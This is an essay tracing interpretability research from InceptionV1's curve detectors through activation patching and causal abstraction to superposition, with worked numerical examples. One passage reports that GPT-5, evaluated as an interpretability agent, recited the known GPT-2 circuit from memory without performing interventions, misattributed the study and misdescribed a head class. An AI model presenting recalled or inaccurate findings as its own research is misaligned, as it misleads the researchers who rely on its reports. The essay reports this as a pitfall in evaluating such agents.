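Most examples in the circuits work came from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the classifier used for the 2017 feature visualisations. It has about 10,000 neurons, which Distill, in its introduction to the series of articles that followed, described as a large number but still small enough for a group to study every neuron.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The group's most thorough study concerned ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each neuron has a grid of activations. The ten neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Most researchers accepted that networks learn to detect edges, but many doubted that they learn to detect ears or faces. The group chose curves because they lie between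 the two and are easy to draw.

*Zoom In* contains seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) developed the first four, which rely on studying a neuron much as a neuroscientist studies a cell.

The first is feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a neuron. For these neurons it always produced a curve, even when the researchers also rewarded variety among the images. The procedure adds only what raises the activation, so the result indicates that the neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that often appears with them in photographs.

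Feature visualisation shows only the strongest responses, so the second argument is based on ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation, without seeing how strongly the neuron, 3b:379, responded to them. His labels matched the activations well. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Across the whole data set, most of the curves seemed to be in patches where it fired weakly or not at all, which the researchers attributed partly to labelling errors.

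Cammarata and colleagues then weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency. On this measure, an activation of 100 that occurs once in 1,000 positions counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and to subtle curves that the labeller had missed, and supported this with pictures of what the previous layer had contributed to each response. Many of the pictures contained faint curves, but the previous layer has its own line and curve detectors, so pictures made from their contributions would probably contain curves in any case.

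The third argument uses drawn curves, which avoid the labelling problem. The best ones raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. Straight edges, which can be seen as curves of infinite radius, produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded an angle into an arc. The drawings also exposed a flaw, because changes that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations.

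The fourth argument came from rotating photographs that activated one neuron. As the photographs turned, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose.

### Reading the weights

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens a network's weights to the instructions in a compiled program, which mean little without knowing what the variables stand for. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives this as the reason people often looked at the weights of the first layer, which act on pixels, but rarely at later ones. To understand a later weight, one must first know what the neurons at both ends respond to.

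The fifth argument is that the weights into a curve detector show how it detects curves. Much of a 3b detector's input comes from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form a curve of that orientation, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence of short, correctly oriented pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

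As an example with invented numbers, suppose the weight is 1 at five positions forming an arch and 0 elsewhere. Detectors for upside-down curves have a weight of −1 at the same five positions, and the offset is −3.

- A complete arch fires the matching early detector at all five positions, so the output is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2.
- A fragment that covers two positions gives ReLU(2 − 3) = 0.
- A wavy line that fires the matching detector at three positions and the opposite one at two gives ReLU(3 − 2 − 3) = 0.

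InceptionV1 compresses the earlier layer into fewer channels and applies a ReLU before using the 5 by 5 weights. To make the published grids, Olah and colleagues multiplied the compression weights and the 5 by 5 weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them. A curve grid is therefore only approximate, unlike OpenBox's maps, but it applies to every image.

The sixth argument is about how later layers use the curve detectors. Neurons that take input from the detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they combine the detectors as one would expect.

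For the seventh, the group rebuilt the detectors from scratch. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial curve neurons with the natural ones and found similar responses over a range of radii and orientations. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda writes that the circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters and that inserting the hand-coded neurons "(mostly)" recovered the network's original performance. The incomplete recovery is unsurprising, because Olah and colleagues had found many small weights whose role they did not understand.

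The reconstruction shows that the written description of the circuit is detailed enough for someone to rebuild the circuit. Nobody could have rebuilt it from the dimension, radius and capacity of the layer's manifolds.

### Symmetry in the weights

Rotating the input moves the response from one curve detector to the next, and the weights have a matching symmetry. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, used a definition from group theory. A function f is equivariant if

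f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is an image, f(x) lists the activations of the curve detectors at one position, and g rotates the image on the left-hand side and shifts the list on the right-hand side.

The group illustrated this with four early and four later curve detectors at 90-degree intervals. Each later detector receives excitation from the early one with the same orientation and inhibition from the one with the opposite orientation. A simplified version ignores positions within the 5 by 5 grids and sets these weights to 1 and −1, with zeros elsewhere. It maps the early activations (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, −1, 0), which a ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the image by 90 degrees changes both the early activations and the output to (0, 1, 0, 0). In the real network, the curve of weights inside each grid rotates too.

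Under perfect symmetry, the weight between two detectors depends only on the angle between them. Four detectors in each layer have sixteen connections but only four distinct patterns, and ten evenly spaced detectors have a hundred connections but only ten patterns. The researchers compared this to finding the same function copied throughout a program. They found similar families for other transformations, such as colour detectors in different hues, circle detectors of different sizes, and mirror-image pairs of dog snouts. Convolution had already saved them much more work, because a convolutional network has one neuron per feature where a brain needs tens of thousands of copies at different positions.

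They also tested whether the families would appear in a network designed to be symmetrical. They forced half its neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half to respond the same way however the image was rotated. Its accuracy was "abysmal", because they hadn't tuned it, but it learned detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp bends and the parting of fur, much like those in InceptionV1. The group counted this as a successful prediction. Because the rotated copies were built in, the experiment tested only which features the network would learn, and the researchers judged the resemblance by comparing pictures.

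The symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate. The ten curve detectors leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Several of these directions responded to curves in the missing orientations. The autoencoder split one double-curve neuron mainly into two single-curve features and a smaller double-curve feature, which shrank further when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. These were selected examples, not a systematic survey.

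As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the activations of the whole family of curve detectors trace a closed loop in activation space. Each point on this curved structure stands for an orientation, so a person can name it. The circuits group found the loop by characterising the neurons one at a time. Gorton's additional detectors suggest that there is nothing special about having ten detectors, and that the continuous range of orientations may describe what the network represents better than any particular set of detectors.

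### Dogs, cars and neurons with several meanings

The other circuits in *Zoom In* detect objects. One spans four layers and recognises dog heads. Separate sets of neurons respond to left-facing and right-facing heads, and each set inhibits the other. A later neuron combines them and responds to heads facing either direction. As part of the evidence in his talk, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

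Another circuit detects cars by combining windows at the top of a neuron's receptive field with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, and no neuron is dedicated to cars. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition.

The group's standard example of a polysemantic neuron was 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs, and the fronts of cars. It had already appeared in the *Feature Visualization* article. Images optimised to activate it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars might share.

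Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for interpreting weights. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine one at a time. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each, or to train networks that would not mix meanings, but they had no method for either. Gorton later called such neurons a significant barrier to the original project.

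According to Olah's slides, the group understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Coverage was therefore much lower in the later layers, which contain most of the objects people ask about. Some of the cleanest circuits in the equivariance article were also hand-picked, according to its notes.

The researchers wrote of spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. They had expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. Cammarata and colleagues argued, however, that a glance at the visualisations is usually enough to find a neuron's main function, and that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors immediately. That may be true of curves, but a glance can also mislead. One neuron in the layer after 3b seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles, until photographs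 showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans. The researchers admitted that whether to call it a curve detector or a detector of tilted circles is a matter of judgement.

### Evidence for universality

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for their third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Others had already shown that different networks develop correlated neurons and similar hidden layers. The group did not think this was enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be different features. The same objection applies to most geometric comparisons of whole layers.

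Independent work supports the claim that networks share features, at least for curves. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, examined single units as a physiologist would and found many that are selective for the curvature of a boundary, much like cells in V4, a visual area of the brain. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes vision transformers that, despite their very different architecture, also build curve detectors out of line detectors and then combine them into more complex detectors. Neither result shows that networks share features for dogs or cars, where a network has more ways to reach the right answer.

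### Which standard of evidence

Researchers in 2020 disagreed about whether meaningful features exist. Some thought they obviously do. Others thought that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns people can't perceive. Still others, including Morcos and colleagues, thought that the neurons easiest to interpret are not the most important ones. Olah and colleagues thought researchers disagreed partly because they lacked the vocabulary to distinguish clearly between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object.

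*Zoom In* closes by comparing interpretability to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, whose members don't agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge results. Olah and colleagues wrote that deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark that scores interpretability methods, while researchers who study how people use computers preferred to test whether explanations help users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful. The group wanted to study a network more like an organism and check whether statements about it are true.

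"Zoom In" (2020) argued that it is hard to make a true and precise statement about a whole network, but possible to make one about a small circuit and test it by editing the weights. Such statements are narrow in scope, because even a proven statement about ten neurons reveals little about how the other 10,000 behave. The researchers hoped that, with enough effort, people could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. They had shown this for parts of a few circuits but not for a complete network.

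"Zoom In" (2020) also defended its qualitative results by comparing them to early microscopy. Microscopes had existed for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made them a scientific instrument, and the discovery of cells was a qualitative result.

This discussion leaves out topology, region counts and manifold capacity, although the lead writer had proved theorems about topology six years earlier. The group argued against benchmarks, user studies and simple explanations of entire networks. The essay therefore contains no refutation of geometry that could explain why researchers moved from geometry to circuits in 2020.

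### Named parts and the first explanation

According to the first explanation of the shift, the circuits work on InceptionV1 supplied the meaningful units that the geometric programme had lacked. People could name these units, check each one separately and combine them into larger units.

The method could also find features that the researchers did not expect, such as high-low frequency detectors, which confused them at first. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Network Dissection and manifold capacity both rely on labels, so neither would have revealed a pattern that nobody expected.

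This supports the first explanation, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Nobody is known to have spent thousands of hours applying geometric tools to a single network, so some of the difference may come from the labour rather than the ideas. But it is hard to see how a geometer would have used those hours, because a Betti number or a capacity is complete once computed, while a half-understood neuron leads to further questions about its inputs and outputs.

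The loop of curve orientations complicates the explanation further because it has positions that can be named, which Betti numbers and region counts did not offer. Geometry could therefore describe meaningful structure, but the older measures gave researchers no way to find out which structures to describe. In this case, they learned that by naming neurons first.

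## Interventions on directions and components, 2018 to 2025

*Zoom In* recommended testing claims about a circuit by editing its weights. The second explanation of the shift is that such tests were decisive, because researchers could change a direction or a component and watch the network's behaviour change, but could do nothing similar with a Betti number. This explanation is right only if the tools arrived early enough to influence what people chose to study and geometry had no equivalent.

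### Setting a coordinate during a run

Let a be a layer's activations for some input, and v a direction of length 1. The dot product v · a is the input's coordinate along v. To give that coordinate a new value t without changing anything perpendicular to v, a researcher replaces a with

a′ = a + (t − v · a) v

The common interventions on directions differ only in the choice of t:

- Projecting a direction out sets t to 0, which gives a′ = a − (v · a) v. If v is the axis of a single neuron, this ablates the neuron, or switches it off.
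- Patching along a direction takes t from a run on a different input.
- Steering adds a fixed amount α to the coordinate, which gives a′ = a + αv.

For example, if a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

| Intervention | Coordinate along v | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (2, 1) |
| Projecting v out | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Patching from a run with coordinate 5 | 5 | (3.8, 3.4) |
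| Steering with α = 1 | 3 | (2.6, 1.8) |

Researchers usually obtain a steering vector by subtracting one average of a model's activations from another. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of averaging the activations for several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones.

Researchers also intervene on whole components, such as the attention heads that carry information between words in a transformer. They can set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over other inputs, or patch in its output from another run.

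To see how much a patch achieves, suppose that a language model's score is its preference for "Mary" over "John" as the next word. The following numbers are invented. On the clean sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the score is 3. In the corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, and the score is −1. The researcher runs the corrupted sentence again with one head's output copied from the clean run, and the score rises to 2. The patch has restored

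(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

of the effect. Such percentages need not add up to 100% over all components. If two heads carry the same information, each may restore 75% by itself.

### Removing curtains and adding doors

*Network Dissection* had matched neurons to objects by comparing where a neuron was active in an image with where the object appeared. But a neuron can be active wherever there is a tree without causing the tree to appear. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neurons cause objects to appear in the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic pictures.

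They forced a set of units in one layer either to zero or to a constant k typical of the object, then let the later layers, f, finish the picture:

ablated image = f(0, other units)

image with insertion = f(k, other units)

A separate network measured how much of each picture showed the object. The average causal effect is the average amount after insertion minus the average amount after ablation, scaled by how common the object is. There are more than 10^35 ways to choose 20 units from a layer of 512, too many to test, so the researchers gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1. They optimised the strengths for the largest effect, with a penalty that kept the set small.

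Bau and colleagues switched off sets of 20 units in a GAN that generates conference rooms. Depending on which 20 they chose, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. They suspected that an object is hard to remove when the training pictures of a scene almost always contain it.

The effect of turning units on depended on the surroundings. Forcing 20 door units on in pictures of churches added doors to buildings, especially near windows or bricks, in a size and style that suited the building. The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed the door in those places, but the researchers did not know how.

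They also used ablation to repair the generator. It took about ten minutes to find 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching these units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test used pictures in which the faulty units were highly active, so the improvement applies to flawed pictures and not to the GAN's average output. Still, counting regions and measuring manifold capacity had not produced a practical benefit like this.

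### Comparing a network with an algorithm

If disabling certain units removes curtains from an image, those units matter for producing curtains. An explanation of a network usually also claims that the network computes particular quantities and combines them in a particular order. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for such claims in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adding three numbers computes x + y at some location and adds z later. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations at that location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activations in place of its own. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with an exact predicted output. If the network's output matches the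 hypothesized algorithm's under such swaps for every pair of inputs and every intermediate quantity, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

For a realistic case, Geiger and colleagues used pairs of sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "not". The networks had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and one based on an older design, the LSTM, got 46%. The sentences came with an algorithm that always finds the right answer by comparing matching phrases. For each step of the algorithm and each candidate location, the researchers ran swaps between 1,000 examples, or a million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. For almost every step, BERT had a sizeable group,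 while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The algorithm therefore accurately described even BERT on only some of the sentences.

The same experiment compared interventions with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a layer's activations. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location, but swapping it affected the answer as predicted at only a few. A network can therefore contain information that it does not use. Manifold capacity has the same weakness as probes, because it doesn't show whether later layers use the separation it measures.

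Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, expressed ablation, patching, steering and several other methods in the same formal terms. To grade imperfect explanations, they used interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as a search for such approximate abstractions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same kind of test to train a network to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would.

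### Twenty-six heads that choose a name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, picks the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

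Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. The replacements came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so they removed the information about which name occurs twice. The method identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. A head "attends" to a word when it gives that word a high weight.

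| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and signal its position |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and make the name movers attend less to "John" |
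| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The nodes of this circuit are attention heads rather than features, so it is coarser than the circuits in InceptionV1. Causal methods evidently don't depend on first finding meaningful directions.

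Separate experiments tested the claimed roles. To test whether the name movers copy names, one experiment checked how often the name they were given was among the five highest-scoring words. It was over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another experiment replaced the signal from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in a signal for a different position had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching from a sentence with a different name in the same position had less than 8%. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and very little about the name itself.

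The researchers then kept the 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over the three-name sentences. The score difference fell by 0.46 from the original 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of it. They called this property faithfulness. They left the feedforward layers between the attention layers in place, and the model can't do the task without the feedforward layers after the first. The 87% therefore depends partly on components that the explanation does not cover.

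Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would mislead the model. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A sentence of the same form about John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

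### Why nobody patched a Betti number

Patching needs a quantity that has a value for each input, but Betti numbers describe sets of points. A single run gives one point in each layer, and a point always has one piece and no holes, so its Betti numbers never vary. The number of linear regions has no value for a single run because it describes the whole input space.

The affine map that OpenBox extracts applies to a single input, but changing it requires changing its neighbours too. In the toy ReLU network from the start, the two activations sum to zero for all inputs between −1/2 and 1/2. Suppose someone gave that middle piece a slope of 1 and kept it at zero at x = 0. It would reach 1/2 at x = 1/2, where the next piece still starts at 0. A ReLU network is continuous, so the next piece would have to move too. A programmer could overwrite the output for the middle region alone, but this would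 bypass the network's computation without testing anything about it.

The neurons behind the map are easy to change, but each is active in many regions, so editing one changes many maps at once. The experiment is therefore naturally described as an edit to a neuron rather than to a map.

Some geometric quantities do allow intervention. Take the radius of an object manifold. If c is the centre of the activations for cats, then

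a′ = c + s(a − c)

moves each cat image's activations towards the centre. With s = 1/2, the manifold's radius halves. An experimenter who knows which images show cats can apply the formula during each run, let the later layers finish, and see whether the network makes fewer mistakes. Cohen and colleagues stopped short of this in 2020, although the GAN experiments had fed altered activations to later layers two years earlier.

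A similar test of topology is possible but ambiguous, as the toy network shows. Its first layer turns class B into two separate pieces, one on each axis. There are at least two ways to make them one piece:

- Exchange the two activations of every point on the vertical axis. The two pieces now coincide, their sums are unchanged, and the network still classifies every point of B correctly.
- Set both activations of every point to zero. Class B becomes a single point in the corner, and the network assigns all of it to class A.

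Both interventions reduce the number of pieces from two to one, but the first causes no errors and the second causes as many as possible. The number of pieces therefore has no definite effect on the output, and a better tool would not change this.

Positions on a curved shape don't have this problem. The 2023 theory by Geiger and colleagues lets a researcher apply any reversible change of coordinates before swapping values. On a ring, one could describe each point by its angle and distance from the centre, then swap only the angle. Goodfire has since moved a simulated car by pushing activations along a fitted curve.

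The second explanation is therefore right about Betti numbers and region counts, which are unsuitable for patching. The only obstacle to intervening on the radius of a manifold or a position on a ring was that nobody had built the tool or thought to use it.

### Which came first

The order of events fits the second explanation poorly. Olah was working with neurons and directions by 2017, a year before *GAN Dissection*. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues knew of only two earlier general methods based on interventions inside a network, both from 2020. They also cited narrower studies, including one from 2018 on how language models track grammatical agreement. Morcos and colleagues had also ablated neurons in 2018, but the circuits articles on InceptionV1 made little use of ablation.

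Intervention was also not limited to directions at first. Bau and colleagues cited two 2016 papers in which researchers changed a GAN's random input and observed how the picture changed. One of them, *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, has a geometric title.

Causal tools explain the growth of research on components and directions after 2020 better than they explain the first moves away from topology, which they can't have caused if they came later. After 2020, more of this research concerned language models. Feature visualisation has no easy equivalent for words, so researchers needed other evidence of what an attention head does. Patching provided that evidence as a number that other researchers could check.

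### Backup heads and dormant directions

Interventions are less decisive than the clearest examples suggest. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their function. Relying on this ablation alone would have made the name movers seem unimportant. The researchers added eight of the other heads to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues reported similar backup behaviour in large language models in 2023.

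Faithfulness tests don't detect such omissions. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by comparing the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The differences were small when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But a search for the worst combinations found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference, so the circuit leaves some of what the model does in this task unexplained.

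Patching along a direction can err in the opposite way and make an unimportant component seem important. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how. Suppose a component has two neurons. The first neuron's activation differs between two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the output but is normally dormant. For illustration, let the activations be (2, 0) for input A and (−2, 0) for input B.

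We now patch from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two neurons. The coordinates along v are √2 for A and −√2 for B, so the formula adds 2√2 v = (2, 2) to B's activations and gives (0, 2). The second neuron goes from 0 to 2, a value it has for neither input, and the output changes. Copying both neurons from A instead gives (2, 0) and leaves the output as it was, so the change caused by patching along v does not show that v carries the information that distinguishes A from B.

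Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the position of the names, but it lay in a feedforward layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They expect similar directions in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate a feature. They did not reject patching, however. In the residual stream they found another direction for the same position signal, and further experiments confirmed its role. In this case, they knew where to look from earlier work on the circuit.

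### Editing facts in the wrong layer

A successful edit may also reveal little about where a network stores information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, gets right. Causal tracing locates a fact by adding random noise to the words for its subject and then restoring the original activations layer by layer. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise reduced it to 0.001. A layer's effect is the share of this lost probability that restoring the layer recovers. The other method, ROME, replaces a fact with a false one by editing the weights of one layer.

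ROME does not seem to work by overwriting the stored fact, because its edits were not reliably more successful in the layers where tracing located that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between editing success and the tracing results was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

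This may be partly because ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They concluded that tracing shows which layers carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. If so, the tracing results could still be correct, but a successful edit doesn't confirm them. Makelov and colleagues proposed that an edit like ROME's has about the same effect as a patch along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact.

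This weakens any argument that the feature-based approach prevailed because interventions confirmed its claims. Researchers became able to change a network's behaviour, but this was only loosely connected to understanding it.

### The same circuit as a test case

The Mary and John circuit remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the model fails on some prompts and earlier research on the circuit allows comparison. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the paper's prompts right, compared with 99.3% in the original study. The prompts and scoring may differ, but the original measure was also lenient. The average probability of the right name was just 49%, and an answer counted as right whenever "Mary" scored higher than "John", even if a third word scored higher than both. The 87% faithfulness score would also miss such errors because it compares the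 same two names.

Another drawback of using a well-known circuit as a test is that a system can match most of the published circuit from memory, without performing a single intervention. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that carry out interpretability research, reproduces an explanation of the circuit by the language model GPT-5. The explanation lists "canonical heads" from the published literature and attributes the original study to Anthropic, although the researchers worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong name's score, without mentioning that they do so by redirecting the name movers' attention.

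## Superposition and the polytope proposal, 2022

Patching shows whether a component matters, but only after someone has chosen that component to test. Wang and colleagues could try every attention head in GPT-2 small because there are only 144, but a layer of neurons has infinitely many directions, so they can't all be tested. In an informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah wrote that finding the right components is arguably the central task of interpretability.

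### Why an explanation needs parts

Olah's argument begins with the curse of dimensionality. The volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by checking what it does in each part of its input space. If images differ in 30 properties, each either present or absent, there are more than a billion possible combinations. But if each property can be understood separately, it is enough to describe the 30 properties and how the network combines them.

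A computer's memory has an enormous number of possible states, but programmers can reverse-engineer a program by dividing the memory into variables and working out what each one holds. Olah concluded that researchers must likewise decompose activations into pieces they can understand independently, unless some special trick makes this unnecessary. Attention-only transformers are one exception, because researchers can describe their operations directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

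One possible reply is that only realistic inputs matter, and that these lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Olah wrote that he had once been "quite invested" in this approach. By 2022 he thought that the manifold of natural images must still have very many dimensions, since an arbitrary object could enter almost any photograph from any side. The manifold was too large to understand as a whole, which is a reason for his change of approach that his 2025 comment on topology does not mention.

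The argument partly begs the question against geometry. Its first step is fair, because any useful explanation has to be shorter than a list of everything the network does, and a Betti number or a capacity easily meets that condition. But the demand for independent pieces comes from the comparison with computer programs, which people deliberately write with separate variables. Nobody designs a network's activations that way, and Olah assumed that they consist of independent features. If they don't, his own method fails too, and a summary of the whole layer may be the best anyone can do.

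However, such a summary leaves out too much for someone who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer. The standard also allows curved shapes. One definition Olah favoured was that features are whatever independent units a representation can be decomposed into. The flattened manifolds of DiCarlo and Cox, with one coordinate for a face's identity and others for its pose, would qualify. Even Olah's example of the photograph suggests a decomposition, because the kind of object and its position are separate coordinates that a person can name. His objection applies to studying the manifold as a whole, as researchers did with the geometric measures of the 2010s.

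### Two features on one line

Feature researchers could not meet this standard in 2022 either, because so many neurons were polysemantic. They suspected that superposition was the cause. Elhage, Hume and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that superposition occurs, so for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) they built a network small enough to analyse completely.

The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

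h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction representing feature i in the compressed space. Training minimises the squared errors (x_i − x′_i)², weighted by each feature's importance.

Take two equally important features and a single dimension. The network could reserve the dimension for one feature and always guess the average value of the other. Or it could store them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no offset, so that h = x1 − x2 and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

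- The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the output (0.8, 0), which is exact.
- The input (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5 and the output (0, 0.5), also exact.
- The input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong.

Sharing the dimension therefore causes errors only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the expected loss is p²/3 from sharing the dimension and p/3 − p²/4 from reserving it for one feature. Sharing gives the lower loss when p < 4/7. At p = 0.05, its loss is about 19 times lower.

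Elhage and colleagues compared similar formulas with networks they trained at many levels of feature sparsity and importance. Like the formulas, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. The researchers called this a phase change.

The ReLU lets two features share one dimension. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce (0.8, −0.8), which is wrong even though only one feature is active. A purely linear network therefore never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. Large layers also have room for many more features than this example suggests, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

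"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer, which makes that layer's axes special. Features then tended to line up with neurons. As the features became sparser, neurons with a single meaning gave way to neurons that several features shared, and some networks contained both kinds. If real networks behave similarly, this would explain how InceptionV1 can have clean curve detectors alongside a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. The paper also describes small networks trained to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, which shows that superposition can support at least some computation as well as storage.

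### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When a network had two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance, it stored more of them as sparsity increased. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

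In a regular pentagon of this kind, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If one feature has the value 1, its neighbours get values of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the other two get cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset reduces the positive ones.

Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that each feature receives as

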